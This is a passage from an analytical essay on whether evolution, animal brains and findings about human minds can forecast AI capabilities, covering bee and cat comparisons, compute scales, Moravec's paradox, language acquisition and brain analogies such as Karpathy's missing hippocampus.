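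Evidence from 2026 further weakens the comparison with human evolution. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues separated AI models' errors into a part that repeats across attempts and a part that varies. A system steadily pursuing a wrong goal should make errors that repeat. But the longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of their error that varied, so their failures looked more like confusion than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

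All these models had limited powers, and people could watch and retrain them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about systems with options unlike anything in their training. The experiments are direct evidence about close predecessors of such systems, and human evolution adds one weak example of what happens when options multiply.

### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Some people also argue that human-level AI can't be very hard to build because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who asked how easily intelligence evolves would live on such a planet and look back on a history in which it had evolved. They would see the same if intelligence arose on every second planet. The bare observation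 that intelligence evolved has a probability of one in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is one.

The conclusion depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Some hold that our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. On that view, it does support the idea that intelligence evolves easily.

To illustrate what we can still learn, Yudkowsky imagines a large crowd of people who each have five hours to open five locks. The easiest lock takes ten hours on average and the hardest takes a hundred, so almost everyone fails. The few who succeed are lucky with every lock. In so short a time, a hard lock is about equally likely to open at any minute, so every way of dividing up the five hours is about equally likely among those who succeed. On average, they spend about 50 minutes on each lock, whether it is a ten-hour or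 a hundred-hour lock, and have about 50 minutes left over.

The same holds for improbable steps in evolution. The time a step took in our past does not show how improbable it was, but hard steps should come fairly evenly spaced. If there were $n$ of them in a period $T$, the chance that a given one took no longer than $x$ is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{T}\right)^n$$

If evolution had five hard steps in five billion years, the chance that a given step would be as short as five million years, roughly the time from early *Australopithecus* to modern humans, is about 0.5%. For 50 million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans, it is about 5%. So the late part of human evolution probably did not require extreme luck, though the origin of life or of complex cells, which took far longer, may have.

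If evolution got past an early hard step by luck, that would weaken the evolution anchor as an upper bound, but the same step might not delay engineers who take another route. Evolution took around a billion years to produce complex cells and about as long to produce many-celled bodies, yet engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. People also make wheels easily, while natural selection has almost never produced a freely turning wheel because a half-formed one is useless to an animal.

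Selection effects also undercut part of Cannell's case. He noted that we find no ruins left by other intelligent species that stopped breeding and died out, which we might expect to find if intelligence often had that effect. But no other species is known to have reached that stage, so we have only one case, and if humans had died out early, nobody would be here to observe it.

Independent origins of intelligence partly avoid the problem. Observers must find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they need not find intelligent animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree. Crows make tools and octopuses solve puzzles, and their lineages split from ours more than 300 million years ago, the octopus's much earlier than the crow's. These animals are evidence that evolution could get from simple nervous systems to flexible problem-solving without extraordinary luck.

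Octopuses and crows provide no evidence about evolutionary steps that came before their lineages split from ours. If the first neurons or the first complex cells were a fluke, all three lineages inherited it. Neither octopuses nor crows developed science or cumulative technology, so our only evidence about that final stretch is how little time it took humans, and it happened only once.

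## Can animal brains and animal behaviour predict what AI systems can do?

Crows and octopuses suggest that flexible intelligence can evolve more than once, but some forecasters want to use animals to make more precise predictions. Most animals have smaller brains than people, so we might expect AI systems to match animals first. If a network with an insect's computing power can do what the insect does, a network with a person's computing power might do what a person does. Cotra used this reasoning to support her biological anchors, claiming that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation.

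### Bees and networks on similar tasks

In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked Cotra's claim using *few-shot image classification*, in which a learner sees a few examples of each kind of image and then has to sort new ones.

Her evidence about bees came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a maze, passed a sample picture and then chose among four pictures on a far wall. A tube at the matching picture led to sugar solution. After three days and about 80 rewarded visits, the bees chose the identical picture about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In a later test, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, but one was of the same kind (a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape). The bees again chose that picture about 60% of the time, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures by kind.

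Shor compared the bees with a 2019 network that sorted small images into five kinds after seeing one example of each. The network was right 72.8% of the time, and she estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices. Every network on the list she consulted beat that estimated 55%, so she used the weakest one.

The network needed about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per image. For the bee, Shor combined a count of a million neurons and a billion synapses with Carlsmith's figures for human neurons. She assigned a third of the brain to the task, which gave 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose:

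$$4 \times 10^{9} \times 5 = 2 \times 10^{10}$$

By this estimate, the bee used about a thousand times as much computation as the network. If a transformative model had the same advantage over the human brain, Cotra's median would move from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor was very unsure of the result and moved her own estimate only to 2045. She also took the result as mild support for Cotra's method, since estimates of a brain's computing power are uncertain by a factor of about a hundred.

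The factor of a thousand depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If a bee chooses in one second, the factor falls to 200. The network only sorted images, while the same part of the bee's brain also does other things. Carlsmith had guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex to classify images, and if the same range applied to the bee, the factor would be between 3 and 100. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the comparison favoured the network by a factor of about 50, and correcting for that would leave the network with a twentyfold advantage. The bees also needed far fewer practice tasks than the network, though evolution may have prepared them for such tasks.

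Shor's study did test Cotra's method to some extent, because a millionfold or larger gap would have counted against it. But the size of the gap depends on the task. Shor notes that a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer, and nobody uses that ratio to forecast AI. She chose image classification partly because learning from a few examples seems relevant to learning new jobs, but mostly because researchers had tested both bees and networks on it.

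Similar scores can also come from different processes. Medical Xpress (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers gave bees and humans the same test of how they learn statistical patterns in what they see. Both learned the patterns automatically, but they used fundamentally different computations, which the researchers thought might help explain why humans became better learners. If so, enlarging a network that matches a bee may not be enough to make it match a person.

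### One scale for brains and networks

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who also argued that evolution had succeeded in aligning humans, put animals and AI systems on a single scale. He called it *cumulative optimization power* and defined it as

$$P = C \times T$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in each step of learning and $T$ is the number of steps. A bee's brain has about 10⁹ synapses. Cannell allowed each one 100 operations a second and counted the million seconds or so that a bee takes to mature, which gives 10¹⁷. For an artificial network, $P$ is the computation used in training.

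| System | $P$ (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Network that plays Atari games (2013) | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, which classifies images (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft (2022) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, a language model (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell proposed that performance is proportional to $P$ when a system's design is flexible and efficient enough. He then projected the growth of training computation and estimated that AI would be about as capable as bees between 2012 and 2016, as ravens between 2016 and 2024, and as humans between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, would arrive by 2032.

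The model seems to fit well, but the fit depends on a ranking that nobody measured. Cannell thought most people would put the Atari network near a bee or a lizard, and VPT near a cat. Without a unit of intelligence, "proportional" can only mean that ranking by $P$ and ranking by intelligence give the same order, and many other rules would produce that order. For example, the number of neurons alone puts the six animals in the table in the same order as $P$. These animals therefore provide no evidence that training time matters, or that ten times as much computation brings ten times as much ability.

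Cannell also had many choices to make. He picked his examples "semi-randomly" and before doing the calculations, but he added the comparison with VPT after publication. His figure for the bee's brain is about eight times Shor's. Such differences are easy to miss in a list that spans fourteen orders of magnitude, because a tenfold error hardly changes the ranking.

Whales are a harder case. Cannell estimates that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons and humans have 15 billion. He answers that the whale matures about 50% faster, but even if that halves its training time, its $P$ would be about a fifth higher than ours, assuming synapses increase in step with neurons. He adds that the open ocean offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools, and he credits language and culture with much of the human lead over other animals. These explanations are plausible, but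 they rely on causes outside $P$.

The language models released since then are a better test. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, twice Cannell's figure for a human, but it could not do most human jobs. This is evidence against a strict proportional rule, but less so against Cannell's forecast, because he allowed for an error of about a factor of ten, expected that AGI might need new algorithms, and gave a date that is still six years away. His model is more useful as a claim that AI needs roughly this much computation than as a claim that this much is enough.

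### The steeper line for hominids

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used animals to argue that an established trend can change. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 he showed a graph of animals' brain mass against their body mass. Such graphs use logarithmic scales, on which biologists have usually fitted a straight line:

$$\log(\text{brain}) = \log a + b \log(\text{body})$$

If the slope $b$ is 0.75, an animal ten times as heavy as another has a brain about 5.6 times as heavy. Hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, follow a steeper line. Sutskever thought training larger models on more text was reaching its limits, and cited hominids as a precedent for a new kind of scaling.

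The biology partly supports him. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, compared about 1,500 mammals and found that brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in large species, so a curve fits the data better than a straight line. Humans still stand out when the curve is used. Relative brain size changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as the average across mammals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* estimates that the human brain is 238% larger than expected for a primate of our size and ancestry.

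According to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, australopithecines, the ape-like ancestors of our genus, had brains of the usual size for primates of their body size, and the steep rise in relative brain size began with *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mainly within species, rather than in jumps from one species to the next, and that growth sped up in more recent lineages.

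Sutskever's graph shows that a trend across many species can have an exception, but it doesn't measure ability. Both axes measure size, whereas scaling trends in AI relate computation to performance. Venditti and colleagues also found that relative brain size changed almost as fast on the branch leading to a small African mouse as on the human one, yet mice have not developed technology. No one could have predicted the hominid line from the apes that came before it. A forecaster who accepts the precedent still doesn't know whether or when AI will follow it, or what would cause the change.

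A few months before the talk, OpenAI released a model that did better the longer it reasoned. This was evidence from an AI system that AI could scale in a new way, and developers learned from it which resource to increase.

### Smarter than a cat?

Other researchers use animals to argue that AI still has a long way to go. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared language models with a house cat in an interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). A cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 synapses each, or about 1.6 × 10¹² synapses. GPT-4 was said to have eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or about 1.8 × 10¹² parameters. LeCun asked why a model of that size was not as smart as a cat, and concluded that something big was missing from its design.

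Cannell had estimated almost the same number of synapses for the cat. But he judged AI systems with similar computation to be roughly as capable as cats, so he concluded that size explained ability. The arithmetic can't settle the dispute, because the two men disagree about how smart the systems are. It also equates a synapse with a parameter, although Language Log notes that a synapse is much more complicated.

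LeCun named the abilities he meant, which Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* lists as a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning. He also wrote in 2023 that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before that of humans.

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He has in mind the ability to learn continually by predicting what will happen, trying things and seeing the results. He regards language as a thin layer on top. Patel thinks we need to explain what makes humans special, since no animal can go to the moon. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people can hunt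 seals in the Arctic only because they copy skills that earlier generations worked out. Sutton accepted this account but considered culture a small addition to what animals already do.

Some items on LeCun's list have held up better than others. GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, which requires reasoning and planning that no cat can do. It also solved most of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, in which the player has to find out what each action does. This involves a little of the trial-and-error learning that Sutton cares about, but the system's parameters stay fixed while it plays. Developers can save notes for a model to read later, but this is not yet the lasting learning that a squirrel does every day.

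None of these tests requires a body, so they are weak evidence of whether AI understands the physical world as a cat does. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, thought in 2024 that capable robot cats were still some way off. But robotics research casts doubt on the idea that physical skills have to come first. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that training on robotics data has so far brought no gains on other tasks, while robots have benefited a great deal from models trained without a body. One of its examples is DeepMind's 2022 system Gato, which was small by current standards, so larger systems might still show such gains.

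LeCun's predicted order has already failed for software work, because AI systems became useful programmers without first gaining the abilities of a cat. It could still hold for fully human-level AI, which would include physical work. Sutton's claim is harder to test because it concerns how much of human intelligence we would understand, and a system can do a job without anyone understanding how. The comparison with cats therefore deserves little weight in forecasts of office automation, but more in forecasts of household robots.

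### Why one ladder doesn't work

Claims about "bee-level" or "cat-level" AI assume that animals and AI systems can be ranked on a ladder, where each can do everything those below it can do, and more. Animals can't be ranked this way. Bumblebees can learn a rhythm and recognise it at a different speed or through a different sense, as Barron reports in *Flexible abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees*. Scientists had thought that only humans, a few other mammals and some birds could do this. Other researchers have trained honey bees to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. Living bees, lizards and cats are also not stages on the way to humans, since their lineages have been evolving for as long as ours.

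AI systems fit even less well. Patel observed that they can solve hard mathematical problems that almost no animal can, but don't learn continually as all mammals do. Sutton recognised this as Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa.

We can still rank a cat and an AI model by averaging their abilities, but the weights then decide the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a model scores 9 out of 10 for software and 2 for moving around a house, while a cat scores 0 and 8. If software has weight $w$ and movement has weight $1 - w$, the model ranks higher when

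$$9w + 2(1 - w) > 8(1 - w)$$

which is true whenever $w$ is more than 0.4. Someone who cares about office work and someone who cares about robots can accept the same scores and still rank the two differently. A forecaster avoids this problem by naming the task she wants to predict.

### What animal psychologists check

Animal psychologists have long had to judge minds that cannot explain themselves, and their methods apply to AI better than their rankings of animals do. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move.

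Researchers now control for such cues. Zhang's team kept changing the position of the rewarded picture, so the bees could not find it by learning its location. The team also ran a test in which all four pictures matched the sample, and found that the bees could not locate the sugar by smell.

AI systems pick up cues too. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's credit that appeared on many of the horse pictures. Researchers can test for this by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether the score falls. For example, in the letter-counting test, GPT-4 did far worse when the right answer was a less common number, which suggests that it was not simply counting.

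The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan argued in 1894 that, when interpreting an animal's success, we should not credit it with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain what it did. This rule is known as *Morgan's canon*. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn by accident, over several weeks, to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. A passer-by who saw only the result might have thought Tony understood latches.

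LeCun applies similar reasoning to language models. Clark (2024), in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, reports his view that they seem to reason when they are only repeating what they have memorised. Memorisation is sometimes the simpler explanation, but not always. There are about a trillion ways to pair two numbers below a million. A model with 100 billion parameters could not store every sum separately, so if it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it has probably learned some general procedure. The canon also shares a weakness with LeCun's cat comparison, because "higher" and "lower" assume that mental processes can be ranked on a single scale. For a neural network, we often do not know which of two processes is simpler.

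Researchers need to interpret an animal's failures as carefully as its successes. Elephants seemed unable to recognise themselves in mirrors until Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave three of them a much larger mirror in 2006. One then repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the reflection. Shor found a similar problem with the bees, which probably saw each picture as blurred as a 20 by 20 pixel image from where they made their choice. They did no better at finding an identical picture than at finding one of the same kind, so their mistakes probably came from poor eyesight rather than difficulty with categories.

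The same check works for AI. If a model fails a hard task, researchers can give it an easier one that uses the same software and instructions. If the model also fails the easier task, the obstacle may be the set-up. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when different software managed its context. That software might be like the elephants' larger mirror, which let them show an ability they already had, or it might solve part of the task itself. Researchers could find out by removing the software's features one at a time and seeing which ones affect the score.

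## Do findings about human minds and brains predict what AI will find hard?

Forecasters have also used facts about people to predict which abilities machines would gain first and which they would lack. Three of these predictions are specific enough to check. Moravec thought skills that evolved long ago would be hard to automate. Linguists argued that a learner could not acquire grammar from examples without built-in knowledge of it. In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared language models to a brain with some parts missing.

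### Old skills and recent ones

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He thought that seeing and moving had evolved over a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. On this view, people are very good at the older skills, and mathematics seems hard only because we are bad at it.

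Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a fuller mechanism. Describing every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution therefore cannot have stored most of what a brain knows in the genome, and must instead have improved the brain's layout and how it learns. Such improvements build up only for old skills where getting better greatly helped animals survive and breed. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well when those around it communicate badly. Erdil concludes that people have much better algorithms than machines for learning to see and move, but not for learning algebra. Machines can also make up for worse algorithms by learning from more data.

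He adds that forecasters can look at how much people vary at a task. People differ little in the skills that natural selection has optimized most, and we tend to call those skills easy. So the wider the gap between a typical person and the best after equal training, the sooner AI should be able to do the task. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novel-writing and parts of senior management relatively early. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs for longer.

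The order has mostly held so far. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By January 2026, AI systems had found proofs for some of the lesser open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In programming, METR's time horizon has reached about a working week. Household robots are far behind. The company 1X began taking orders for one in October 2025, with plans for human operators to steer it remotely through chores it had not learned.

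Driving fits less well. It depends on sharp eyesight and quick movements, yet Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, over four years before any AI system reached a one-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems true because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, so neither attracts much interest. If 100 tasks are split equally among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, human difficulty has no connection with machine difficulty. But if researchers ignore four-fifths of the tasks on which people and machines agree, they still discuss 30 tasks that are hard for people, and 25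 of those are easy for machines. The essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* concludes that human and machine difficulty are unrelated rather than opposite.

Erdil's list partly escapes this criticism because he wrote it in advance. But by the end of 2024 anyone who followed AI would have put programming ahead of plumbing, so his success is only slight evidence for the evolutionary mechanism. Narayanan's explanation is that AI gets very good at reasoning where it can practise millions of times and find out at once whether it was right, which is possible in chess but not in legal argument. The two explanations usually predict the same order, so the cases where they differ are the most informative.

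| Task | Old skill under strong selection? | Cheap practice with feedback? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | No | Yes | Gold-medal standard in 2025 |
| Programming | No | Mostly | Tasks of about a working week |
| Designing AI evaluations | No | No | METR's staff found none of the results useful |
| Walking on rough ground | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Four-legged robots managed it by 2020 |
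| Plumbing | Yes, for hands and eyes | No | Still a human job |

The explanations give different predictions about designing evaluations and about walking, and in both cases the evidence supports the feedback explanation. A group in Zurich trained the robots in the table entirely in simulation, then walked them through mud, snow and rubble. These are only two cases, and Erdil also counts data as a cause, so the question is how much evolution explains beyond feedback and data. It may still explain why robots need so much practice.

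Narayanan also points to vision, which defenders of the paradox used to cite as a hard problem. Seeing is one of the oldest skills, but machines became good at recognising objects within a few years of 2012, when researchers began training large networks on graphics chips. The main ideas behind this advance existed before Moravec's book came out. Machines can quickly learn a skill that they have lacked for decades, and Narayanan warns that people who rely on the paradox may feel too safe from robots. He is less convincing when he says that open-ended reasoning, such as in scientific research, is still very much unsolved, since OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

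Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, defends arguments from the brain by comparing them with the usual alternative, which is to assume that future AI will be a better version of present AI. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that omitted programming, mathematics and image generation. When AI cannot do a task at all, there is no trend to extend, and facts about people may be the best guide available. This is a good reason to use Moravec's paradox to predict AI progress in surgery, but not in programming, where people can now measure AI's performance.

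### Learning grammar from examples

Children hear sentences such as "The man is happy" and questions such as "Is the man happy?" They could infer a rule that moves the first "is" to the front, or one that moves the "is" of the main clause. The first rule is simpler, but it turns "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind, and none made that mistake.

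The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences that would distinguish the correct grammatical rules from the alternatives, so they must be born with a bias towards the right kind of rule. Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. It also suggests that a machine without a similar bias could not learn grammar from examples alone.

Language models are close to being that machine. Nobody gives them rules about nouns or clauses, yet they easily form questions like the one about the tall man. One success is enough to refute the general claim. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue similarly about the belief that human minds must work with symbols. Some of the best evidence for that belief was people's ability to combine ideas and learn quickly, and neural networks now show similar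 abilities. The paper notes, however, that these networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, just as language models learn grammar from people who already have it.

The models also needed far more text than a child. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) states that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Some recent models exceed even that, such as Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses the comparison of a person who meets 100 million words in 13 years. At that rate, getting through Llama 3's training data would take well over a million years. A defender of Chomsky can fairly reply that the models did not learn from the poor stimulus his argument describes.

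The BabyLM Challenge tests that reply by having teams train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) organised the first competition. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 competition had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including hard ones.

Other results are less impressive. Researchers tested small models on sentences such as "What did the cat chase?", in which "what" stands for the thing chased. The models partly learned this link, but often failed to apply it to new constructions and did not fully learn the limits that stop English speakers from asking "What did you meet the man who bought?" In a study of pragmatics (how people use context to work out what a speaker means) in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025), models trained on up to 100 million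 tokens did better than those trained on up to 10 million, but worse than children.

These experiments weaken Chomsky's argument about children but don't settle the question. The argument failed as a forecast about machines because a machine can read more words than any child could hear, a difference unrelated to grammar. Machines lose this advantage where there is little data to learn from. For example, nobody has an archive of what plumbers feel with their hands, so the human ability to learn from few examples may matter much more for robots than it did for language.

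### The missing hippocampus

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy likened the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, to a piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer, because it learns equally well from text, sound or video. He compared step-by-step reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex, and training by reward to that of the basal ganglia. "But where's the hippocampus?" he asked. People need the hippocampus to remember events. After a surgeon removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, Molaison could still hold a conversation but could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him.

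Karpathy thinks models lack people's ability to keep learning from experience. People remember their work from one day to the next, and he supposes that sleep moves some of it into the brain's lasting connections, whereas a model starts each new conversation with the same parameters as before. He listed this lack of *continual learning* among the reasons companies could not yet employ a model as they would an intern, and he put AGI about a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported that he also warned that companies were exaggerating what their agents could do.

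In the same interview, Karpathy was wary of comparing AI with animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built in the skill, whereas developers start by training a network to imitate text from the internet. He calls the results "ghosts". This is in tension with his list of brain parts, because if developers are following such a different route, they may not need a part that evolution needed. He was not sure that developers should try to copy the brain.

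If we treat the comparison as a claim that AI needs a counterpart of the hippocampus to do long tasks, it has a real mechanism behind it. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it forgot the first set of sums while learning the second. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain avoids this problem by storing new events quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them to the cortex gradually. Artificial networks thus have a problem that the hippocampus seems to solve, which is a better link than most analogies with the brain have.

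But the problem arises only if a system learns by changing its connections, and a language model can also keep new information by referring back to the exact text in front of it or saving notes in files. Patel calculated that Llama 3's parameters hold about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text, while its temporary memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token it is reading, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. People can hold only three or four things in mind at once, so they need a hippocampus to get through a week's work, but a model may not need an equivalent.

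METR's measurements suggest that findings about the brain do not predict what AI will find hard, at least for some kinds of work. The longest time horizon was a few hours when Karpathy spoke and around a working week about a year later, although the models' parameters still didn't change while they worked. Either models don't need something like a hippocampus for tasks of this length, or their saved notes already count as one.

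The claim could still hold for jobs that depend on experience. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, so a newcomer can do them from the instructions. In METR's original study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of a piece of software to fix problems in it. Much of that gap presumably comes from what the maintainers had learned over months. A time horizon does not measure whether AI can learn this way.

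Researchers are trying to build the step that Karpathy compared to sleep. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own notes about a passage and then update its parameters on them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33% before. As it trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, much as the 1989 network had. Patel suggested to Karpathy that continual learning might appear by itself if developers rewarded models for remembering from one session to the next. Karpathy doubted it, and the question is still open.

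Karpathy chose which brain parts to include based on evidence from models. He thought developers could perhaps leave out the cerebellum, even though it contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. He included the hippocampus because he had noticed that models do not remember, and he used its name for what was missing.

Karpathy based his date for AGI on his experience in the field, not on the brain. He said that he had watched people make predictions about AI for some 15 years, that the remaining problems seemed difficult but solvable, and that when he averaged this out, it felt like a decade. He also had direct evidence from writing an unusual program called nanochat, for which coding agents had been of little use. But in January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from typing most of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. This happened without anyone adding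 a component that corresponded to another part of the brain. His date can't be checked for years, but the agents' improvement has already weakened one of his reasons for it.

### What has passed between neuroscience and AI

Some findings about brains have helped people build better machines. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network that detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image and then combines the results. LeCun trained a network of this kind, called a *convolutional network*, to read handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet used the same design in 2012.

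Borrowing the brain's design worked because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. The design also wasn't enough on its own. Karpathy halved the error of LeCun's network by rebuilding it with 33 years of better algorithms, but he needed more data and computation to go further. The brain's design has since become less important. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a transformer without it did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

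In another celebrated case the idea went from AI to neuroscience. Sutton's *temporal-difference* method, published in 1988, learns from the gap between what a program expected and what it then finds:

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived and $V$ is the future reward the program predicts. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. An untrained program predicts no reward, so $\delta$ is 1 when the juice arrives. A trained program's prediction rises from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, so $\delta$ is 1 at the light and $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ at the juice. If the juice does not come, $\delta$ is −1 when it was due.

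In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow the same pattern as Sutton's learning equation. The cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey learns that a signal precedes the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and they go quiet if the juice doesn't come. Sutton had drawn on studies of animal learning, so the match was not a complete coincidence, but he had not designed the equation to describe these cells. The match is good evidence that brains and machines can share an algorithm, but it did not show how soon learning from reward would produce a useful assistant.

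Such successes are less common than the history of the field might suggest. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, writes in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* that building directly on knowledge of the brain has generally not been the most effective approach. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, notes that biology gave AI its foundations but that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biology. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence". In the 2025 BabyLM competition, many teams gave their models material in a planned order, as one might teach a child, but the most effective entries changed the network's design or the way it trained.

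Lampinen finds the methods of cognitive science more useful than its discoveries. His colleague Stephanie Chan wanted to know why language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt without being trained to do so. She knew from linguistics that most words are rare and that a word which appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. She suspected that these two properties explained the ability, so she trained networks on artificial data with and without them. She found that together they were enough to produce it.

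It is also unclear how well neuroscientists understand the brains that others want to borrow from. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. They simulated the chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Disabling nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and disabling about as many stopped every game, but disabling some stopped only one game.

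Each transistor carries out a tiny step that has nothing to do with any particular game, so a researcher who concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong. Other standard methods also found patterns in the chip's activity without revealing how it works. The experiment shows how little we can infer when damage to one part removes one ability. It does not show that neuroscientists' findings are wrong, because a brain is not a chip and neuroscientists combine several kinds of evidence. Molaison's surgery showed that a human brain needs a hippocampus to remember events, but not what some other system would need.

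### A workspace that nobody designed

Neuroscientists have had more success in telling AI researchers what to look for. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without our noticing, and a small shared "workspace" makes a few pieces of information available to all of them. We can report what is in the workspace and reason with it. Other processing happens outside it, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of how we adjust our posture as we read.

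Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A transformer passes its text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change in these numbers at one layer affects the last layer, from which the model chooses its words:

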